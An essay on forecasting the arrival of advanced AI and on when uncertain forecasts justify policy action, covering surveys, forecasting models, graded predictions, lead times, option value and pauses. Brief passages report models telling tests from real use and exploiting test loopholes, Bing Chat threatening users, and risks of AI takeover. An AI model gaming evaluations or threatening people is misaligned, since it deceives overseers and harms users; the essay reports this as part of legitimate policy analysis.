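The two answers from the survey by Grace and colleagues are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the researchers expected the automation of every occupation to come 69 years later. The AI Futures Project notes that their answers also changed greatly when the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year in which it would reach a given probability. Researchers who had thought it through would not be so sensitive to wording.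 These surveys are good evidence that AI researchers lacked a consensus, but they don't give much support to any particular date. Even so, the average respondent did not consider very early dates absurd, since the forecast with a 2047 median also included a 10% chance by 2027.

The AAAI poll had no question about when AGI would arrive. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI in 2028, through a method that nobody was using in March 2025. The poll is better evidence about feasibility than about timing, because most respondents thought that AGI required a new discovery rather than an extension of existing methods. Later events are some evidence against that opinion. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding agents became useful at the end of 2025 without visible progress on supposed obstacles such as lasting learning. More computing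 power, data and reinforcement learning seem to have been enough for that, though useful coding agents are still well short of what most respondents would have meant by AGI.

Forecasting platforms have an advantage over surveys because users who forecast badly lose points or play money. This incentive is weak for AGI, because the questions may not be settled for years and users cannot build a track record on them in the meantime. Crowds on these platforms have also been badly wrong on questions that were settled. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that the crowd, Lifland included, had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge.

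Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they tend to be vague about probability. Anthropic wrote that it "expects" powerful AI by early 2027, which sounds like a probability above 50%, but its chief executive has at other times said only that this "could" happen. Clark later gave a probability of a little over 60% for a narrower ability, with a deadline almost two years further out. The two forecasts are compatible only if Clark thinks the extra time adds little probability, or if Anthropic's statement expressed less confidence than it seemed to.

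### What a model adds

A forecasting model shows which assumptions produce a date. The simplest of those that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used in August has three inputs: how many times faster AI makes programmers now (u), the speed-up at which AI could replace them (U), and how many months the gain over unaided work takes to double (D). The wait in months is then:

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

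Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

The present speed-up is very uncertain. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The average in Anthropic's April survey of its staff was 4. The formula gives May 2029 if the true figure was 1.2 and September 2027 if it was 4. Disagreement about the present speed-up alone can therefore move the forecast by 20 months, though better measurement could settle it.

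Other models extrapolate growth that nobody expects to continue forever. The AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that if the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A similar calculation by Wiblin in July, using only Anthropic's recent growth, reached that level by early 2028. Wiblin's date is almost four years earlier because it rests on five and a half months of exceptional growth at one company. Neither the AI Futures Project nor Wiblin treats the result as a straightforward forecast.

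In August the AI Futures Project compared three forecasting methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue, and found that they gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but the encouragement is limited because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods.

### Predictions that came too early

The founders of AI research were overconfident. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

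Sceptics are right to bring up these failures. AI research has existed as a field for about 70 years without producing human-level machines. If this were our only evidence, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures, would give a chance of about 7% that they arrive in the next five years. Anyone who gives a much higher figure needs further evidence, such as measured trends. The early researchers had no comparable evidence and extrapolated from a few programs that played draughts or proved theorems in logic. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't show that the trends of 2026 will stop.

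Some later predictions look more accurate so far. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, then in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg both settled on the late 2020s in about 2000. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record by the standards of the time. That is fair to Kurzweil and Legg, but AGI has not arrived yet, and when many people guess, somebody will be close. Moravec used much the same method, and his first date was wrong.

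More elaborate versions of the method have since erred towards late dates. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* something like a human brain, and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI on AI research and got 2040. Computing power and methods improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

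### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, dated 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

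| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| AI speeds up AI research by a stated amount | Behind the predicted pace |

The scenario placed the take-off from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

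The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Taking each prediction separately, rather than grouping them by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors thought this a worse guide. The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The authors also graded their qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace. They were probably right that the first agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users, but a less friendly grader might have been stricter about agents that supposedly work "like employees". They published the spreadsheet behind the numerical grades, so others can check those.

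A larger limitation is that many people who rejected the story's ending also expected better coding agents and higher revenue in 2025. In a survey of forecasts for that year, respondents predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI adds that someone can expect it later simply because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards it. Such a forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive, or get the scores wrong and the timing right.

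The grade for how much AI speeds up research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario, has also changed. In February, it was behind schedule. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues placed it five months ahead. If METR's estimate is right, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year but underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by the end of its second.

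### Predictions that came too late

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks, as measured by METR, that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

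METR may never be able to settle the original prediction, because its tests became unreliable above 16 hours. But even if the horizon had gone back to doubling every seven months, it would have passed 24 hours in September. She was wrong partly because she extended the long-run trend and added only a little for the possibility that the recent, faster trend was the real one. An outcome above her 80% mark should happen one time in five, so this miss alone would not show that her ranges were too narrow. However, the title of her post ends with "(again)", which suggests she had made a similar mistake before.

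Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. That autumn, Greenblatt gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, mainly because the trend pointed to a horizon of only about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that horizon by February 2026.

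By spring, Greenblatt had nearly doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just under 30%. The biggest surprise was how well agents did on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt had expected agents' time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times as long. In April, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's view that timelines should be radically shorter if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's staff four times as productive. Greenblatt made these forecasts before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra's reading of that assessment implies a productivity gain well above fourfold, while Tadepalli's sceptical reading implies one well below it, so they disagree about whether Greenblatt's condition has been met.

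Anthropic's own prediction also looks too fast, judging by Greenblatt's attempt to spell out what it required. To reach powerful AI in March 2027, agents would have had to be able by September 2026 to complete most engineering tasks that take a company's engineers many months, and by December to take over virtually all research engineering. That autumn, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of tasks that take two to four hours. Anthropic's agents might be better, but they would have a large gap to make up. A related forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a near miss. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the company's own code.

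Opinions about AI progress have swung much more than measurements of it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he described an earthquake in the profession. Experts' timelines began to shorten just as Wiblin was finishing a video on why they had lengthened. Throughout this period, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its faster, post-2024 rate, and GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was in line with that trend.

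### One group changes its mind

The AI Futures Project has published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to follow its reasoning through several reversals.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Lifland's median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group's forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, but the group did not give new medians in this form.

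The December 2025 model pushed the forecast for automated coding back by three to five years, more because of a change in the modelling than because of new data. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo still felt that full automation of coding was at most five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

In April 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's revised tasks and three new models that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months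 at his new pace, so his impression of Opus 4.6 accounts for roughly a third of the shift in his median.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The group described its timelines as slightly shorter and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Less than three months later, it made a much larger revision after METR's assessment contradicted the assumption that had lengthened its timelines the previous December. That assumption may still have been reasonable given the evidence available in 2025. But if METR is right, anyone who relaxed when the dates moved later lost most of a year of preparation.

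### Who benefits from an early date, or a late one

AI companies have reasons to predict powerful AI soon, since doing so helps them raise money and attract staff, though the same predictions also invite regulation. Safety organisations depend on donors and readers, who may care less about a danger forty years away. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, also have an interest in their position, and academics who work on alternatives to language models would lose standing if language models turned out to be sufficient for advanced AI.

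These motives don't make a forecast wrong, but they matter more when outsiders cannot check the evidence. If a company would announce "2027" whatever its internal results were, outsiders learn nothing about those results from the announcement. The AI Futures Project sensibly argues that such statements still deserve a little weight. If nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that they will, so it is some evidence that they will if some people there think they can.

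Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. The AI Futures Project published later forecast dates while its best-known work had "2027" in the title. Kokotajlo also planned his finances around his forecast, writing in February 2024 that he expected to need his money within three years. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people have been wrong about AI since the 1950s.

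Social influence may distort forecasts more than money does, because people notice it less in themselves. Lifland, who has been unusually frank about this influence, had a median forecast of 2060 in 2021, partly because of a belief that people drawn to AI safety tend to have short timelines. In 2024 the median moved from 2038 to 2035, at least in part because Lifland was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Lifland could have been learning from them or conforming to them, and it is difficult for a forecaster to tell which.

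Forecasters in this circle also rely on one another. In August, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than his own reading of the data suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the post about Anthropic, and Cotra thanked the other three for their help with her November post. These exchanges probably catch mistakes, but they also mean that a shift by all four in the same direction is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

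### Should moving dates count against a forecaster?

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. It then stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so the predicted wait shrank as time passed. This does not fit critics' frequent complaint that AGI is always the same number of years away. The complaint is fairer about the next twelve months, when his median moved more than three years later and the wait grew.

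Forecasters who learn from evidence must change their dates, but the direction of the change should be unpredictable. Someone who postpones a date every year should have noticed the pattern and started with a later one. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, which counts in its favour, though a forecaster who overreacts to news would also do this.

How much a forecast moves helps to distinguish learning from overreaction. For a yes-or-no question, one measure is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability until the question is settled. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p*, this total averages *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 20%, the average is 0.16, which a single jump to 60% already reaches. Someone who jumps to 60%, falls back to 20% and then returns to 60% has a total of 0.48 before the question is settled. One such case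 could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is overreacting.

This test requires more than median forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's record is too short for a firm verdict. Still, the swings in its forecasts suggest that each of its published distributions was too narrow, or that it gave too much weight to its latest model. Mowshowitz sees both faults in the wider reaction to METR's assessment. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, and that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

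Anthropic's prediction will get a clearer test at the start of July 2027. Greenblatt proposed calling it false if AI is obviously unable at that point to automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Greenblatt gave powerful AI only a 6% chance of arriving by then, and assumes Anthropic meant 50%. On that assumption, a reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should favour Anthropic's judgement by about eight to one if powerful AI has arrived. If it has not, the reader should favour Greenblatt's by only about two to one, because a 50% forecast fails half the time.

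## When a forecast justifies acting before the system exists

A government that waits until July 2027 to see whether Anthropic was right, and then starts a measure that takes three years to work, will not be ready until 2030. It can avoid that delay only by acting on an uncertain forecast, as people do when they insure a house or build a sea wall. The simplest rule is to act if

p × A > C

Here p is the probability that the system arrives, A is the harm the measure would avert if the system arrived, and C is the cost of the measure.

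Suppose the system would cause a loss of 1,000 and a measure would avert 2% of that loss, or 20. If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking if the probability that the system will be built is above 1/20, or 5%. If it costs 15, the probability must be above 15/20, or 75%. Someone who thinks the system has a 30% chance of being built should therefore take the measure if it costs 1 but not if it costs 15.

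The 2% is usually the least certain of these numbers. If the measure averts only 1% of the loss, the required probabilities double to 10% and 150%, so the expensive measure would not be worth its cost even if the system were certain to arrive. Critics of an expensive measure may therefore do better to question whether it would work than to argue about when the system will arrive.

Some measures are useful even if the system never comes. A water company that replaces its old control software is also better protected against ordinary criminals. If that protection is worth 0.6, the cheap measure has a net cost of 0.4 and is worth taking at any probability above 2%.

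### Lead time

A measure helps only if it is working before the system arrives, so p should be the probability that the system arrives after the measure is working. The invented April 2025 forecast in the previous section gave a 10% chance of arrival by about the end of March 2027 and a 50% chance by some date in 2030. Under that forecast, p for a measure that takes three years depends heavily on when work starts.

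| Start | Ready | Chance that the system arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | April 2028 | 25% |
| April 2026 | April 2029 | 38% |
| April 2027 | April 2030 | 47% |

Waiting from 2025 to 2026 adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of acting too late. If the measure would avert a harm of 20, that year of delay raises the expected harm by about 2.6, which is more than the cheap measure's full cost.

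A planner who aims to be ready by the median date accepts an even chance of being too late. Many would rather aim for the date by which the system has a 10% chance of existing, because being ready early requires only some extra upkeep, while being ready late may waste the whole effort. Engineers likewise design flood defences for floods that are unlikely in any given year, because a wall that holds back only typical floods is not much use.

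The 10% date also depends less on whose forecast one trusts. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and a 10% chance that it arrives within about three years. The median in Grace's survey for machines that outdo people at every task was 17 years later than Lifland's median for automated coding, but both had a 10% date in 2027. The agreement is rough because these forecasts concern different milestones, and early dates are bound to bunch together because none can fall before today. Still, a government that planned by the 10% date would have less need to decide which expert was right.

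The 10% figure is arbitrary. By the simple rule, the cheap measure is worth taking at a 5% probability and the expensive one only at 75%, so no single percentage suits both. The time left until the 10% date may also be shorter than the lead time. In the example, a three-year measure would have had to start in March 2024, a year before the forecast. A planner who is already too late to be ready by the 10% date can still choose between being somewhat late and very late, but needs the whole distribution to make that choice. Money spent on being ready for 2027 is also not available to prepare for 2035.

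The arrival date may also be the wrong deadline for preparation. *Timelines to what* reports that Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI would automate AI research by March 2031, but thought that only about 40% of "decision importance" fell before 2033 and another 40% fell after 2036. On that view, people will still have important decisions to make after the system exists, and a measure ready in 2033 could help with most of them. Someone who expects to lose all control soon after automated research begins would instead treat the arrival date as nearly the end of useful preparation.

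### What waiting is worth

The simple rule compares acting now with never acting, but there is usually a third choice, deciding later. Waiting may be better because the evidence may improve, a measure designed early may fit the wrong system, and some choices cannot be undone.

Early preparations can easily fit the wrong system. In 2017, before large language models existed, someone preparing for advanced AI might reasonably have pictured programs that learn to win strategy games from scratch. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that such a program would be much harder to teach human values than a model trained on human writing, so work on controlling game-playing programs might be of little use for language models. More recently, developers have gotten more of their gains from later rounds of training and from giving models more computing power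 when they answer. A rule written in 2022 that classified models only by the size of their initial training would now miss much of what makes a model capable.

Economists call the advantage of deciding later option value, and it can be calculated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 60% chance of arriving and that a measure started today would be ready in time and avert a harm of 20. If the measure started a year later, it would be too late in one in five of the cases where the system arrives. The table shows the expected gain, after costs.

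| Cost of the measure | Start now | Wait a year and learn whether the system is coming | Wait a year, learn nothing, then start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The measure that costs 10 passes the simple rule today, since 60% of 20 is 12. But waiting is better if decisive evidence arrives within the year, because the planner will then pay only if the system is coming. If no evidence arrives, the measure will no longer be worth its cost after the delay. For the measure that costs 1, starting now is best even if perfect evidence is only a year away, because waiting could save so little money.

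So for expensive measures, a lot depends on how much a year of waiting would teach. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a counterexample of sorts, since it changed many forecasters' minds within two weeks, and anyone who had put off a costly decision from August to November 2026 would have made it with much better information. (They might also have had three months fewer to act on it.)

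If later AI can do the preparing, that may be a reason to wait. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises people to postpone whatever they can, because later AI systems will supply more and better thinking, but to do a quick first analysis anyway in case they have misjudged what can wait. A commenter on the essay considers a case with a 50% chance that AI will later do almost all of the work, which roughly halves the expected value of doing it now. Since the best project of one kind is quite often more than twice as good as the best of another, the halving matters but does not rule the work out.

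### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Over a hundred experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

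AI companies have already faced the dilemma with biological weapons. In 2025, several of them tested new models and could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. They released the models with extra safeguards, which was a fairly modest response to an unproven risk. If withholding the models had been the only available measure, acting without proof would have been much harder to justify.

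Waiting does not always bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A planner who expects testing to get harder has less reason to wait for test results.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require the label sooner. Their fifteen proposals for AI include registering the most capable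 models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, none of which requires prior agreement on which risk is real.

In the table above, waiting beats acting only in the column where the planner learns something, and the planner will learn nothing in a year if no one is collecting the evidence. For the measure that costs 10, a rule that reliably produced decisive evidence within the year would be worth up to 1.6, the difference between 3.6 and 2.

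Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think that the evidence will not accumulate on its own. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because a court might read the document. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. And a good record can mislead them about disasters that have not happened before, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

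Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, and some recent remarks about AI are uncomfortably similar. But by 1965 researchers had been counting deaths from lung cancer for years. Nobody can count deaths caused by a system that does not exist, so an honest scientist might ask for more evidence about AI. The ozone layer, another of their examples, fits better because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

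Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that a badly drawn registration threshold would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, which is negligible beside the risks. That is reasonable for registration. Independent risk assessments cost more, since they need skilled assessors and access to trade secrets, and the reports are useless unless an official has the time to read them and the power to respond. Even so, these costs are modest compared with those of a ban. The scholars whom Casper and colleagues criticise want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and requiring registration commits a government to very little, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

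### Planning for early and late arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own range, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10%, runs from three to a hundred years. He argues this partly because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that most of them are wrong. He also points out that even forecasters known for early dates have wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. On that forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one.

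The Forethought essay also describes how different the world might be if advanced AI arrives late. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, today's leading AI companies may have failed, China may make its own advanced chips, and the public may feel very strongly about AI because of unemployment. Ord concludes that people should be less willing to tailor their plans to current politicians and companies, and more open to ideas that would be hopeless today.

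A wide forecast does not rule out slow projects. On Ord's figures, a book that takes five years keeps 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to come later. It is still the best choice if, before that discount, it is more than 1.25 times (1/0.8) as good as the best quick alternative. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years would need the book to be twice as good. Ord discounts slow projects further because work on AI safety may be more valuable now, while few people do it, but guesses that a project taking five to ten years would still be a person's best option about half the time.

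Some readers of the Forethought essay objected in an online discussion. One gave AI a 50% chance of automating AI research within five years and argued that most people should concentrate on early dates, partly because work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. This is a good argument for some kinds of work, such as security, since a team that learns to protect model weights in 2027 will still know how in 2035. It doesn't hold for measures that use up money or goodwill that can't be recovered, such as an emergency appeal to the public.

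Another reader thought Ord was wrong to say that AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against advanced AI arriving early. This reader thought too many of them do research that would take years to become useful, and that more of them should try to delay the arrival.

In the Forethought note on short timelines, MacAskill and Taylor weigh possible arrival dates for advanced AI by multiplying the probability of each date by the good that a given effort could do if AI arrived then, which they call leverage. They estimate, very roughly, that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated around 2035 than if it is automated by the end of 2027. At the upper figure, a person who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good there. They think experienced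 researchers and policymakers may well manage this, because such people can start immediately. Funders probably do more good in the 2035 case, because it takes time to spend large sums well. The estimates rest partly on political judgements that many would dispute, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it, but the method does not depend on those judgements.

Mowshowitz rejects any plan that would fail if AI came early or if it came late. Applied to each project separately, this test would rule out writing the book or training a doctoral student. It makes more sense applied to everything a country or movement is doing, because slow projects can prepare for a late arrival while quicker ones prepare for an early one. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to turn out well, so the projects that prepare for an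 early arrival have to be ways of gaining time.

### The case for preparing now

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most detailed case for preparation beyond making AI safe. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and could easily start in the next ten years. The research effort of the world's scientists grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI systems grows hundreds of times faster. They argue that once AI contributes as much to research as people do, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade.

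MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly about the speed of decisions. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, one of the negotiators, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a riskier course if forced to decide within a day. The problems MacAskill and Moorhouse expect include new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, and disputes over the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

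Some problems may need attention now because they could arise before any AI can solve them. For example, a group could use fairly capable AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that might have stopped it. A common objection is that all preparation can wait, because nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where spending years searching by hand would be pointless if AI is about to do it far better.

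Other opportunities disappear as time passes. Officials need years to negotiate a treaty or learn a subject, and agreements to share power are easiest while nobody knows who will have it. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so both could gain from a deal today. Once one country had secured those resources, it would have no reason to sign. This reverses the usual argument for waiting, because the evidence that made the danger clear would also remove the uncertainty that makes agreement possible. Acting early is also risky, because a badly designed treaty could last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.

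One argument for preparing despite uncertainty about the forecast is that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary. Another is that preparation has to come early, just as it is too late to buy home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison is fair about timing, but an insurer knows how often houses burn down, charges a known premium and has promised to pay. Nobody can promise that a measure against an intelligence explosion will work.

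The claim of low cost also fits some of their proposals better than others. Training civil servants to use AI is cheap and would be worth doing anyway, but spreading data centres and chip production across many democratic countries would be expensive. Their ideas for slowing the explosion include starting it earlier, so that the changes are spread over a longer period, which is close to the opposite of a pause. Two people can therefore share a forecast and agree that preparation is urgent, yet want opposite policies from governments.

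Conditional commitments can reduce the loss if a forecast is wrong. In an "if–then" commitment, a government or company decides in advance what it will do if a specified warning sign appears. Suppose the measure that costs 15 can be split into 1 now, for tests and legal preparation, and 14 later, only if the tests show that the system is close. It still averts a harm of 20, so it is worthwhile if p × (20 − 14) is more than 1, which requires a probability p above about 17% instead of 75%. If the warning came in time in only half the cases, the threshold would be about 33%.

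The warning sign has to be measurable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Companies can attempt such a measurement, as Anthropic did when it estimated how much of its research Claude leads, but a company that would have to stop work at 50% would have a strong reason to underestimate the share.

### The cost of false alarms

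A planner who acts at a probability of 5% will act unnecessarily in about 19 cases out of 20 if the forecasts are well calibrated. The rule allows for this, since spending 1 on each of 20 occasions to avert a single harm of 20 breaks even. But it includes only the direct cost of each measure.

In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. The episode damaged trust in public health officials. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine but storing it unless the virus began to spread, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm. AI forecasters risk a similar loss of trust. Ord fears that if a widely reported year passes without incident, the public will dismiss the people who predicted it and perhaps everyone associated with them.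 Suppose a measure costs 1 and provides a benefit of 20 if the forecast is right, which has probability p. If a false alarm also does 5 worth of harm through lost credibility, the measure is worthwhile only if 20p is greater than 1 + 5(1 − p), which raises the required probability from 5% to 24%.

Loss of trust matters less if a protective measure doesn't depend on announcing a date. A water company can replace its software without predicting that superintelligence will arrive in 2027.

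A needless pause in AI development would do far more harm, because people would lose the benefits of the delayed systems. Suppose future models would enable medicines that save 50,000 lives a year. If a one-year pause delayed those medicines by a year, about 50,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived, although nobody could name them. A pause might also be hard to end on time, because some of its supporters could always point to a remaining danger.

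The loss from a pause depends on what it covers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Hospitals and firms have barely begun to use what present models can do, so they could keep benefiting for years without better ones. Research at the frontier would suffer sooner, because wider use of present models wouldn't help, for example, a mathematician who needs a stronger one to finish a proof.

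In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group was not opposed to growth, but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. This is a good answer if the risks are real, because a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too. But the risks might not be real, or people might be able to avoid them without stopping. Supporters of a pause need to argue that the danger is likely enough, and the pause effective enough, to outweigh the fairly certain loss of benefits from pausing.

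### Where expected-value reasoning breaks down

Under this rule, a large enough possible harm justifies acting on almost any probability. Suppose the loss is a trillion instead of 1,000. A measure that costs 1 and averts 2% of the loss is then worth taking at any probability above one in twenty billion. Nobody can distinguish a chance that small from zero, so evidence stops mattering, and whoever describes the largest disaster wins the argument. The same reasoning supports the opposite measure, since there is surely at least a one-in-twenty-billion chance that a pause would cause an equally large disaster.

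Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. This rules out the most absurd cases, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and dividing a risk into pieces can bring each piece below it. A one-in-a-thousand danger could be described as a million separate dangers, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and a person who ignored them all would be ignoring a real risk. A more practical remedy is to consider a possibility only if there is some positive reason for it, such as a measured trend or a known mechanism.

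The forecast probabilities of advanced AI are not tiny. Ord's one in five within five years is higher than the risks people routinely insure against. Any one person's effort, however, may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster, and critics sometimes object that careers in AI safety therefore depend on the kind of reasoning that fails above. But voters, and the thousands of engineers who make aeroplanes safer, also have a very small chance of making a difference individually, though all their contributions together probably matter. The objection is stronger against someone who thinks the danger itself has only a tiny probability and relies on the size of the loss to justify acting.

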